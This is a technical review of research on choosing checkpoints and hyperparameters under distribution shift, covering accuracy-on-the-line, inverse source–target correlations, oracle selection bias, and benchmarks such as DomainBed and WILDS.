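In one experiment, they saved ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, after each of 350 epochs on CIFAR-10. The checkpoints lay on the same line as the other models (R² = 0.99), so stopping earlier only moved a model along that line.

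### Why a tight line keeps the gap small

If every checkpoint lies exactly on a rising line, the one with the best source accuracy also has the best target accuracy, and the selection gap G is zero. The accuracy drop can still be large. Suppose the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale:

| Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 pp |
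| 93% | 84.9% | 8.1 pp |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 pp |

Every checkpoint loses at least 7.5 pp, yet source validation picks the right one.

Real points scatter around the line. Suppose that each checkpoint's target accuracy is within ε of f(A_S), where f is some increasing function of source accuracy. Since s has the best source accuracy in the run,

A_T(o) ≤ f(A_S(o)) + ε ≤ f(A_S(s)) + ε ≤ A_T(s) + 2ε

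so G is at most 2ε, whatever the size of the drop. The developer doesn't need to know f to benefit from this. Predicting the target accuracy itself is harder. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, point out that the line alone doesn't provide an estimate without labelled target data.

Miller and colleagues conjecture that ε is 1 pp for shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to its re-creations. G could then be at most 2 pp, which is small but about the same as the gap Garg and colleagues measured on images in RLSbench. They call their results more nuanced than the line. Models can therefore fall close to the line even when the gap is 2 pp.

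Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which two equally common classes form round, normally distributed clouds in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(A_T) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(A_S)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier, so the shift hardly favours one classifier over another.

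This argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned. If later checkpoints rely more and more on a background that is misleading in the target data, the shift reduces their accuracy more than that of earlier checkpoints, and the linear relationship between source and target accuracy can fail.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between source and target accuracy on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The source images come from three hospitals and the target images from another. Models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. R² was 0.40, and 0.39 after averaging each model over ten random seeds.

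Early stopping on source validation data raised R² to 0.77, whereas early stopping on data from a third distribution raised it only to 0.46. Miller and colleagues did not determine why. The higher R² means that target accuracy became more predictable from source accuracy. It doesn't show that source validation found the best checkpoint in each run, because target accuracy would also be predictable if the method always chose a checkpoint 5 percentage points below the best one.

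Adding random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relationship between source and target accuracy, giving an R² of 0.44. When the noise varied along the same directions as the images, R² was 0.93. The Gaussian model predicts this difference, because in that model the relationship is linear when the shift rescales all directions of variation equally.

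Results from other papers are also mixed. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), models with similar source accuracy could perform very differently on target data, but source accuracy was the best predictor of performance on corrupted images. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that validation data from another distribution cannot, in general, be used to select models reliably.

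### When source and target accuracy trade off

Validating on source data is uninformative if source and target accuracy are only weakly correlated, and tends to select worse models for the target if the correlation is negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for negative correlations on Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. To cover a wider range of accuracies, they also trained final layers in groups of 24, penalizing each layer for relying on the same features as others in its group.

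When each pretrained network was plotted separately, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy in nearly all of them, among ordinary models trained for different numbers of epochs. The penalised models made this pattern much clearer. In some networks, target accuracy rose with source accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues attribute this to features, such as the background of a photograph, that are predictive in the source data but misleading in the target data. Ordinary training rewards the model for learning these features.

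They found an inverse relationship between source and target accuracy on four of five further datasets. One task was to sort abstracts of research preprints into 172 categories, with source and target data from different periods. They recorded both accuracies after every epoch, for several training methods and ten seeds each, and found a trade-off between the two accuracies both within and between methods.

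They give two reasons why earlier studies missed such cases. First, pooling results from different pretrained networks can hide the pattern. When they plotted only the Camelyon17 models trained for ten epochs, with all ten pretrained networks together, the falling patterns vanished and the points formed a vertical band, with similar source accuracies and very different target accuracies. Second, selecting models for source accuracy can hide it too. They criticise a study that reported no correlation among models that all scored 98–99% on the source, because its researchers had tuned every model for source accuracy and so left almost no variation in it to correlate with target accuracy.

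The second point also applies when G is measured. Garg and colleagues chose their hyperparameters on source data, so RLSbench may lack runs that were slightly worse on the source but contained better checkpoints for the target. G doesn't include any target accuracy lost by leaving out those runs.

Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common these trade-offs are. Their penalised models are unlike anything a developer would normally train, so the ordinary models and the epoch-by-epoch plots are the relevant evidence for early stopping. One of the other datasets, Waterbirds, is synthetic, and its designers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds. Its target score is also the accuracy on the worst of four groups, so part of the trade-off may come from the change of metric. But Camelyon17 and the preprint abstracts are real data, and they are enough to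 show that a developer can't assume a positive correlation.

### A positive line can hide a negative one

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the linear trend between source and target accuracy, even where the overall correlation is strongly positive. A target dataset may contain some examples on which models with higher source accuracy do better and others on which they do worse. If the first kind dominates, average target accuracy rises with source accuracy and hides the decline on the second.

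Their method, OODSelect, searches for the second kind:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the source data and measure their source accuracy.
2. Record whether each model labels each target example correctly.
3. Fix the size of the subset, then use gradient descent to find a subset on which the correlation between source and target accuracy is as low as possible.
4. Run the search on 60% of the models, choose its settings on another 20%, and report the correlation on the remaining 20%.

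A correlation of −0.3 or lower counted as a reversal. The largest subset that met this threshold covered 77% of the target chest X-rays, about 30% of VLCS (photographs from several collections), a quarter of the images from a new wildlife camera and 6% of the PACS sketches. The PACS models were trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

The main measure was Pearson correlation, which shows how well a straight line fits and can depend heavily on a few extreme models. A developer choosing a model cares about rank, which Spearman correlation measures. The table gives both correlations for four targets.

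| Target | Share in subset | All examples, Pearson | All examples, Spearman | Subset, Pearson | Subset, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 47% | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | 0.81 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.48 | −0.62 | +0.28 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that rank correlation leaves their findings unchanged. That holds for the X-rays and the comments, but at hospital 5 the sign flips. The largest subset there with a Spearman correlation of −0.3 or lower contains 15,000 images, about 10% of the target instead of 41%. (The search minimised Pearson correlation, so one based on ranks might find a larger subset.)

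Source validation can also mislead on the full datasets. At a Spearman correlation of 0.48, the model with higher source accuracy also has higher target accuracy in only about two-thirds of random pairs, if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

### Does the search inflate the finding?

Selecting examples by which model gets them right can easily inflate the size of the subset on which the models' ranking reverses. Suppose two models have target accuracies of 80% and 90% and make their mistakes independently. Only the better model is right on 18% of the examples, and only the worse one is right on 8%. If the 18% are removed, the worse model scores 98% on the remaining examples and the better one scores 88%. The ranking is then reversed on a subset that makes up 82% of the target data, although the two models disagree on only about a tenth of that subset.

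The same padding can occur with thousands of models. Examples that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, barely affect the correlation, so the search can add them to make the subset larger. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That ranking is based on average accuracy over those patients, so the models may not have done worse on each one. A correlation of −0.9 also doesn't show how much the models differ in accuracy, which could be by 20 pp or by 0.2 pp.

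The reversal itself is less likely to be an artifact of the search. If the models' mistakes were independent, a subset found with one group of models would show no reversal in another, but Salaudeen and colleagues found reversals in models the search had not used. When they put different architecture families in the two groups, the strength of the correlations changed but their conclusions held. Random subsets still showed the positive correlation.

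This check uses new models but not new examples, because accuracy on the subset is measured on the same X-rays that were selected to define it. A hospital therefore can't tell whether its next patient belongs to the subset. The known differences between the selected X-rays and the full target set are modest. For example, a category of pleural conditions was present in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all target X-rays. Automatically generated descriptions of the selected photographs did not give consistent results.

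Wrong labels are another possible cause. On a two-class task, a model that is right 80% of the time will match about 20% of wrong labels, while one that is right 90% of the time will match only 10%. Better models would then score lower on the mislabeled examples. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the correlation on the most misclassified examples was near zero. But practically every model gets the examples in the smallest of those sets wrong, so accuracy varies too little between models to show a correlation. On the 7,500 hardest X-rays the correlation was −0.44, so wrong labels may account for some of the effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data and irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative.

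In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive line is "often" an artefact of pooling. In the conference version they wrote "can be", which fits the evidence better. Their result matters most if the mix of examples may change after deployment. Even if the best source model also does best on the current target, the ranking could reverse on a target with more examples like those in the subset.

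### Many models or one run?

These findings are compatible because they compare different things. A correlation over many architectures mostly reflects the difference between bad models and good ones. A developer choosing a checkpoint has already ruled out the bad ones. In this invented example, four different models and four checkpoints of a fifth are tested on the same data:

| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
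|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 40% | 30% |
| Random forest | 55% | 43% |
| Small network | 70% | 56% |
| Medium network | 80% | 65% |
| Large network, epoch 20 | 88% | 74% |
| Large network, epoch 40 | 90% | 73% |
| Large network, epoch 60 | 91% | 72% |
| Large network, epoch 80 | 92% | 70% |

The correlation is 0.99 over all eight rows (0.98 after the probit transformation), but −0.94 over the four checkpoints of the large network. Source validation selects epoch 80, the oracle selects epoch 20, and G is 4 pp. The line correctly places all four checkpoints above the medium network but ranks them in reverse order.

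A narrow range weakens the correlation even without a reversal. Suppose the transformed target accuracies of a large collection of models have a standard deviation of 0.7, so that about two-thirds of the models score between 50% and 92%. If R² is 0.99, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.01 = 0.07, or about 1.6 pp for a model near 85%. Now take a group of late checkpoints for which the line predicts almost equal target accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 0.5 pp). If the scatter is the same as before, R² within this group is

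0.02² / (0.02² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.08

The same line now explains 8% of the variation instead of 99%. The 8% figure is probably too low, because neighbouring checkpoints share many of their mistakes and should scatter less around the line than unrelated models do.

The same caution applies to the R² of 0.99 that Miller and colleagues found across 350 epochs of training. The network is nearly untrained at the start of a run, so the early epochs account for much of the range in accuracy. A more useful test would include only checkpoints within about 1 pp of the best source accuracy. The directional agreement that Keung and colleagues measured comes closer to this because it compares pairs of checkpoints. It varied widely between languages.

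On real data, source scores also predict target scores better at the bottom of the range than at the top. In *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the properties of molecules, models with low source scores also had low target scores, but high source scores did not guarantee high target scores. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) compared five runs that differed only in their random seed and found no strong correlation between source and target accuracy on the worst-performing group. Five runs is a small sample, but developers need help choosing between runs this similar. Source accuracy is therefore more useful for discarding poor checkpoints than for choosing among the best ones.

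The best of the top-scoring models may also depend on the target. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 32 billion parameters to judge how two sentences are logically related. They tracked accuracy on the source and seven target datasets during each run. For each target, they fitted a curve predicting target accuracy from source accuracy, then measured how far each checkpoint was above or below it.

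Boglioni and colleagues did not find that some checkpoints were better at handling shifted data in general. Checkpoints above the curve on one target could be above or below it on another, depending on the model and the training data. Target accuracy also swung widely in runs with OPT models, but not in runs with OLMo2, the other model family. These runs used at most 128 training examples, so longer fine-tuning might behave differently.

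## How much of the measured gap comes from the way the oracle is defined?

Part of a measured gap can be luck, because an oracle that picks the highest of many target scores and then reports that same score overstates its checkpoint's accuracy. The size of this error depends mainly on the number of candidates and the number of target examples. Studies also define the oracle differently. Some choose among the checkpoints of one run, some among finished runs with different hyperparameters, and some among all the checkpoints of several training methods, so a gap of 2 pp under one definition is no evidence of a 2 pp gap under another.

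### The best of many noisy scores

If a checkpoint's true accuracy over the whole target distribution is p, its measured accuracy on n target examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.3 pp for p = 0.80 and n = 1,000. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of 50 checkpoints' scores is probably too high, because choosing the maximum favors scores that sampling error has raised.

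If 50 checkpoints all have a true target accuracy of 80% and make their mistakes independently, the highest measured score is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or 2.8 pp, which gives an oracle accuracy of 82.8%. The checkpoint chosen on source data scores 80% on average, because the target examples play no part in the choice. The measured gap is therefore 2.8 pp on average, although the true gap is zero.

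The same calculation gives the approximate bias in other cases with a true accuracy of 80%:

| Checkpoints compared | 100 target examples | 1,000 target examples | 10,000 target examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.6 pp |
| 50 | 9.0 pp | 2.8 pp | 0.9 pp |
| 100 | 10.0 pp | 3.2 pp | 1.0 pp |

These figures are close to a worst case. If some checkpoints are clearly worse than others, they are unlikely to score highest by chance, so the oracle is effectively choosing among fewer checkpoints.

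Checkpoints of one run also share most of their mistakes. An unusually hard set of target examples lowers all their scores together and doesn't change which one is highest. Two checkpoints can only pull apart on examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share d of the examples for every pair, the bias for 50 equally accurate checkpoints is about

2.25 √(d/(2n))

If the checkpoints are each 80% accurate and make mistakes independently, exactly one checkpoint in a pair is right on d = 32% of the examples, and the bias is 2.8 percentage points. If d is only 4% for each pair, the bias falls to 1.0 percentage point.

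Splitting the target data removes this bias. The researcher chooses the oracle's checkpoint on one part, then scores it and the source-chosen checkpoint on the other, where a lucky score on the first part gives no advantage. With 50 equally good checkpoints, the measured gap would then be zero on average. But this method tends to underestimate the gap, because a noisy choice often misses the best checkpoint. Averaged over many samples, the oracle's score on the examples used to choose it is at least as high as the best checkpoint's true accuracy, and its score on new examples is at most that high. A study that reported both scores would therefore put an upper and a lower limit on the gap.

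### DomainBed's restricted oracle

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used separate splits in DomainBed, their benchmark for domain generalization. It has seven image datasets and nine training methods. Each experiment holds out one domain as the target and trains on the others, with 20 random hyperparameter settings per method. They compared three ways of choosing among the 20:

- **Training-domain validation** is source hold-out validation on the pooled held-out examples from all the source domains. This assumes that source and target examples follow similar distributions.
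- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains several models with each setting, leaving a different source domain out each time, and tests each model on the domain it has not seen. The setting with the best average is then used to train a final model on all the source domains. This assumes that the target comes from the same population of domains as the sources.
- **Test-domain validation** is the oracle.

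The oracle gets only 20 queries per method, one for each hyperparameter setting. It can't use target labels for early stopping, because checking every checkpoint would take many more queries. All models train for the same number of steps, and only the last checkpoint of each is available to the oracle. As an alternative to limiting the queries, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it, a technique from differential privacy.

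They split every domain into 80% and 20% parts. In the target domain, the oracle chose a model using the 20% part, and they reported accuracy on the 80% part. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial parameters and splits, for a total of 45,900 networks. The table gives the results for plain training, which minimises the average loss over all source examples.

| Dataset | Source validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle | Oracle minus source validation |
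|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (coloured digits) | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% | +6.5 pp |
| Rotated MNIST (rotated digits) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% | +0.1 pp |
| VLCS (photograph collections) | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% | +0.4 pp |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% | +1.4 pp |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% | −0.4 pp |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% | +5.5 pp |
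| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% | +0.4 pp |
| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | +1.9 pp |

Most of the average difference comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. On the other five datasets, the oracle's advantage averages only 0.4 pp. On Office-Home, the oracle did slightly worse than source validation, which is possible because checkpoints were selected on one set of examples and their accuracy was measured on another. The standard errors there are 0.5 pp, so the difference is probably noise.

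The choice of oracle can also determine which training method looks best. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features for which the same final layer is optimal in every source domain. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% under source validation and 70.2% under the oracle. Averaged over all seven datasets, it was 1.0 pp worse than plain training under source validation and 0.3 pp better under the oracle. A paper that used target labels to choose hyperparameters for IRM but not for plain training would report a 2.2 pp advantage for IRM. When all the methods used the same selection rule, none beat plain training's average by more than 1 pp.

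Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that oracle results can be too high because the choice uses information about the target that a real user wouldn't have. A limit of 20 queries can also make the results too low, since it leaves most hyperparameter combinations untried.

The oracle selected among finished runs, so the 1.9 pp gap doesn't measure the effect of early stopping. If a run's target accuracy peaked halfway through and then fell, the oracle used only the lower final score. The paper mentions this restriction only for the oracle, so source validation may have been allowed to select earlier checkpoints, in which case the two rules selected from different sets of models.

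### Leakage through selection and pretraining

Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), point out that target information can still influence DomainBed results, because a researcher can try many hyperparameters on the target data first and then submit a narrow range of good ones to the official search.

To measure what such a researcher could gain, they used an oracle that reports the highest target accuracy across all the hyperparameter settings, without separate splits for selection and testing. They call its lead over source validation "leakage". They trained on three domains at a time and tested on three others, using DomainNet and NICO++, a dataset of photographs with backgrounds such as grass and water. They then required the oracle to pick a single setting for two or three target domains at once.

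| Target domains | Chosen for one domain | Chosen for two | Chosen for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 pp | 0.57 pp | 0.53 pp |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 pp | 0.05 pp | 0.04 pp |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 pp | 0.84 pp | 0.72 pp |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 pp | 0.23 pp | 0.10 pp |

Yu and colleagues recommend testing each model on several target domains, because it is harder to fit one choice to all of them. The advice is sound, but the table doesn't show how much of the leakage was real. If the oracle's lead were pure luck, averaging over two equally noisy domains would reduce it by 29%, and averaging over three by 42%. The measured reductions were 24% to 53% for two domains and 35% to 79% for three. Hyperparameters that really help on one domain but not on the others would produce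 a similar decline.

The number of target images is a better guide to the role of luck. NICO++ has about 14,800 images per domain, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.36 pp. The best of ten equally good and independent models would appear about 0.55 pp more accurate than it is. Luck could explain the whole 0.49 pp lead on the last group of domains, but probably not the whole 1.26 pp lead on the group above it.

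Pretraining is the other source of leakage. Most methods in this field start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and some target domains closely resemble those photographs. Yu and colleagues compared training the whole network on the source domains with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. If the network learned most of what it needed from the source domains, training all of it should give better results.

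Training the whole network scored lower on Office-Home, at 65.5% against 67.9%. On PACS photographs the two methods were nearly equal, at 97.4% and 97.7%. On PACS sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, training the whole network scored higher, at 77.1% against 45.9%. It also scored higher on Office-Home, at 57.3% against 43.4%, when the starting network had learned from ImageNet images without labels (self-supervised pretraining).

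Yu and colleagues infer that much of the accuracy on photograph-like targets comes from ImageNet labels rather than the source domains. Training the whole network could also produce a result like the one on Office-Home by damaging good features, but the contrast between photographs and sketches supports their interpretation. This leakage doesn't create a selection gap by itself, because the oracle's checkpoint and the source-chosen one start from the same pretrained network.

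### A new protocol and new rankings

Yu and colleagues propose starting from self-supervised or random parameters and testing on several target domains at once. In their leaderboards, they hold out two domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++, which have six domains each, but only one at a time on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. They choose hyperparameters on source data. To save computing time, they try ten settings, then rerun the best one with two more random seeds, so each experiment needs 12 models instead of DomainBed's 60.

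They ranked ten methods by average accuracy. With a self-supervised ResNet-50, RSC, which during training hides the features a network relies on most, rose from seventh place to second. Fishr fell from third to eighth and SagNet from fourth to ninth, which put both behind plain training. SWAD, which averages the parameters of many checkpoints instead of keeping one, came first on every leaderboard.

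The changes in rank look larger than the changes in accuracy, since only 1.0 pp separates fifth place from tenth in the new ResNet-50 leaderboard. MMD's rise from tenth to fifth probably has little to do with leakage, because its old average included a score of 23.4% on DomainNet and its hyperparameter range has since changed. Yu and colleagues changed the range after finding that MMD's training loss was not falling.

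The new rankings also don't measure the effect of oracle selection, because the old and new leaderboards both use source validation. On the three datasets with one target domain at a time, the number of test domains didn't change either, yet RSC overtook plain training on all three. The cause there must be the new pretraining or another change in the training procedure.

The best evidence for the new pretraining comes from a comparison with networks trained from scratch, which can't have learned anything from ImageNet. The ranking of methods under the old pretraining had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from those networks, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 under the two self-supervised alternatives. These correlations are rough because they are based on only ten methods.

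### Which measured gaps could be luck?

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, uses an even broader oracle that chooses among the checkpoints of all the adaptation methods together. The table compares this oracle with the others.

| Study | What the oracle chose among | Candidates | Same target data for choice and report? | Measured gap |
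|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Checkpoints of one run | 5 to 100, if they saved one per epoch | Almost certainly | About 2 pp (images), 8 pp (tables), 2 pp (text, uncorrected) |
| Napoli and Borin | Checkpoints of one run | 100 | Yes | At least 2.0 pp (new dataset), 5.6 pp (new position) |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Final checkpoints of runs with different hyperparameters | 20 | No | 1.9 pp |
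| Yu and colleagues | Hyperparameter settings | All those tried | Yes | 0.07 to 1.26 pp (one target domain) |
| Xiong and colleagues | All checkpoints of all methods | About 1,500 | Apparently | 6.4 pp on average, compared with the best label-free rule |

DomainBed's largest gaps are real, because its separate splits remove the upward bias. The 5.5-percentage-point gap on Terra Incognita is also more than ten times the standard error of either score.

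Even if a run on tabular data had 100 independent checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone would explain the whole 8 pp gap only if the target set had about 240 examples or fewer. Census and hospital datasets are usually much larger.

The 2 pp gap on images is more doubtful. One of the datasets, Office-Home, has 65 classes and about 60 images per class in each domain. A fifth of these, about 12 per class, are in the evaluation split. When the new class proportions put nearly all the weight on one class, the target may contain only about a dozen images, unless some are repeated.

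The published scores suggest that some target sets shrank to only a few images. In one comparison on Office-Home, with product photographs as both source and target, two methods scored 100% under the two most severe settings. The third scored 83.3% and 87.5%, which match five out of six and seven out of eight. An oracle choosing among 50 checkpoints on so few images could gain many percentage points by luck. This supports the earlier suspicion that the gap grows with severity partly because the target sets shrink.

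For a new body position, Napoli and Borin's gap of 5.6 pp is probably mostly real. Plain training is about 50% accurate there. At that accuracy, luck alone could produce the gap among 100 independent checkpoints only if the target had about 500 three-second recordings (25 minutes of movement) or fewer. For a new dataset, the gap is 2.0 pp, and luck alone could produce all of it if the target had 3,400 recordings or fewer. Recordings of the same person also resemble each other, so they contain less independent information than the same number of unrelated recordings.

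How much of the gap luck could explain in Xiong and colleagues' results depends on the type of scan. Their target sets for brain scans have only about 100 examples. With 1,500 equally good candidates, luck could add nearly 5 pp even if each pair of candidates differed on only 4% of the scans, and the measured gaps range from 4.8 to 9.7 pp. Their largest gap, 10.6 pp, is for a model trained on one collection of chest X-rays and used on X-rays of children. If a fifth of the 5,856 children's X-rays served as the target set, luck would add less than 5 pp even if the candidates' mistakes were fully independent, so at least half of that gap must be real.

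## Can labelled data from other domains choose a better checkpoint?

Labelled data from a domain outside the training set can help a developer choose between training methods or hyperparameter settings, but no experiment has shown that it reliably helps them choose a more accurate checkpoint from a single run. Two sets of experiments by Liu and colleagues tested the choice of checkpoint on its own. In both, the new selection rule made the model's probabilities more reliable but did not clearly change target accuracy.

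None of the rules below uses target data, so the impossibility result for source-only selectors applies to them too, and each must fail on some targets. They could still beat source validation on the shifts that occur in practice.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

Source validation tests a checkpoint on new examples from domains it has already learned from, so it can't reveal that the checkpoint depends on something peculiar to those domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation tests on a domain the model has never seen. Suppose a developer has labelled paintings, clip art and product photographs of household objects, and wants a model for ordinary photographs. To choose a stopping point, the developer would:

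1. Train a model on the clip art and product photographs only, save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and measure each checkpoint's accuracy on the paintings.
2. Train a second model without the clip art and a third without the product photographs, and test each on the domain it missed.
3. Average the three accuracies at each step number.
4. Train a final model on all three domains and keep the checkpoint from the step with the highest average.

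Only a step number carries over to the final model. The scored checkpoints come from other models, each trained on two domains instead of three, so the final run may peak at a different step.

The method also takes a lot of compute, since three source domains require three extra runs for every hyperparameter setting. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) gives the number of runs as the reason papers on new training methods rarely use it.

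Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used leave-one-domain-out cross-validation to choose hyperparameters in DomainBed. With plain training, average accuracy was 3.2 percentage points lower than with source validation. The difference is only 0.8 points without Colored MNIST, which has just two source domains, so each model trained during cross-validation learns from only one.

### Setting aside a validation domain for good

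Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) reserved whole domains for validation in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts such as new hospitals, new cameras and later years. In its wildlife dataset, iWildCam, the training photographs come from 243 cameras, the validation photographs from 32 others and the test photographs from 48 more. In Camelyon17, the training images of tissue come from three hospitals, the validation images from a fourth and the test images from a fifth.

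For each hyperparameter setting, Koh and colleagues kept the epoch with the best score on the validation domains, then compared the settings by those scores. On six datasets, they also tried validating on held-out data from the training domains. The table gives the resulting scores on the test domains.

| Dataset and score | Source validation | Separate validation domains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
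| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.8% | 70.3% | +4.5 pp |
| iWildCam, macro-F1 | 29.8 | 31.0 | +1.2 |
| FMoW (satellite images), accuracy in the worst region | 31.9% | 32.8% | +0.9 pp |
| Amazon reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8% | 53.8% | 0 |
| Py150 (code completion), accuracy | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0 |
| PovertyMap (satellite images), correlation | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |

Koh and colleagues call the results "similar or slightly better", which is fair because each of the three gains is less than two standard errors, judging by the spread between random seeds. The comparison also includes the choice of hyperparameters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping point.

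In another experiment on Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training data, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. That gain of 11.9 pp is much larger than the 4.5 pp, so a hospital that can label even one slide of its own should probably do that before trying to improve its validation rule.

### Why do WILDS and DomainBed disagree?

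WILDS uses its validation domain to score the checkpoints that the developer will choose from, whereas leave-one-domain-out validation scores substitute models trained on less data. The share of data lost depends on the number of domains. Reserving 32 of 275 cameras removes about 12% of them from training, but each inner model in DomainBed usually loses at least a third of its source domains. *OoD-Bench* (2021) replaced leave-one-domain-out validation with a separate validation domain, partly because of this loss of data and partly because of the computation required.

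The two comparisons also differ in how they use the labelled domains. In DomainBed, both rules end with a model trained on all the source domains, whereas in WILDS, source validation leaves the extra domain unused. Koh and colleagues did not test the option of training on all the labelled domains and using source validation, which a developer with labelled images from four hospitals could do. Their result suggests that using a spare domain for validation is better than not using it, but doesn't show that it is more useful for validation than for training. On tabular data, Cai and Ye found that recent records were more useful for training than for validation.

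### The validation domain may not resemble the target

The checkpoint that does best on one unseen domain may not do best on another. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, kept two checkpoints from each of their iWildCam runs, one with the best accuracy on the validation cameras and one with the best macro-F1. On the validation cameras, the checkpoints chosen by accuracy averaged 66.6% accuracy and those chosen by macro-F1 averaged 64.1%. On the test cameras, the checkpoints chosen by accuracy did slightly worse than the others, with 68.6% against 69.0%. Irie and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the data also shifts between the validation and test cameras, but it means developers can't depend on the validation score to choose a checkpoint.

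Camelyon17 has the same problem. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its images looked the most distinctive. Plain training reached 84.9% on the validation hospital but only 70.3% on the test hospital, where results also varied twice as much between random seeds.

On FMoW, Irie and colleagues compared choosing the checkpoint by overall accuracy with choosing it by accuracy in the worst region. Over four training configurations, choosing by the worst region raised worst-region accuracy by an average of 2.4 pp on the validation years but by only 0.5 pp on the test years. Part of the validation gain must have been luck, because the validation score both chose the checkpoint and measured the gain.

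Larger differences between models carried over better from the validation years to the test years. Reducing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 64 to 20 raised worst-region accuracy by 2.2 pp on the validation years and 3.0 pp on the test years. Data from a validation domain may therefore help in choosing a training configuration even when it is little help in choosing a checkpoint within a run.

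### A rule frozen before the test

Researchers can overfit a selection rule, just as they can overfit a model, by trying many rules and publishing the one with the best target results. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, guarded against this by designing a rule on some datasets and testing it on others.

The study is about choosing hyperparameters. Every model trained for exactly 200 steps without early stopping, so the results don't measure the selection gap G. A developer could still use the same scores to choose a checkpoint. Each accuracy is the average of the recalls for each class.

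The study had four stages:

1. **Preliminary study.** On PACS and a set of product reviews, Zaveri compared source validation with a score that was half the mean and half the minimum of the leave-one-domain-out accuracies. With the better of two search methods, the new score changed target accuracy by −0.12 pp on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 pp on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05).
2. **Development.** On VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri trained 64 hyperparameter settings for each of eight target domains and measured all of them on the target. These results led to a new rule. It keeps the 16 settings with the best source validation accuracy, then picks the one with the highest mean leave-one-domain-out accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains.
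3. **Confirmation.** Zaveri froze the rule, then tested it on four wildlife camera locations in Terra Incognita and ten car models in SVIRO, a dataset of synthetic images of back seats.
4. **Diagnosis.** With all the target results known, Zaveri looked for reasons and tried variations.

Subtracting the standard deviation favours consistent settings. A setting that scores 70%, 72% and 74% on the three held-out domains gets 70.4. It beats one that scores 60%, 74% and 85%, which has a higher mean but gets 62.8.

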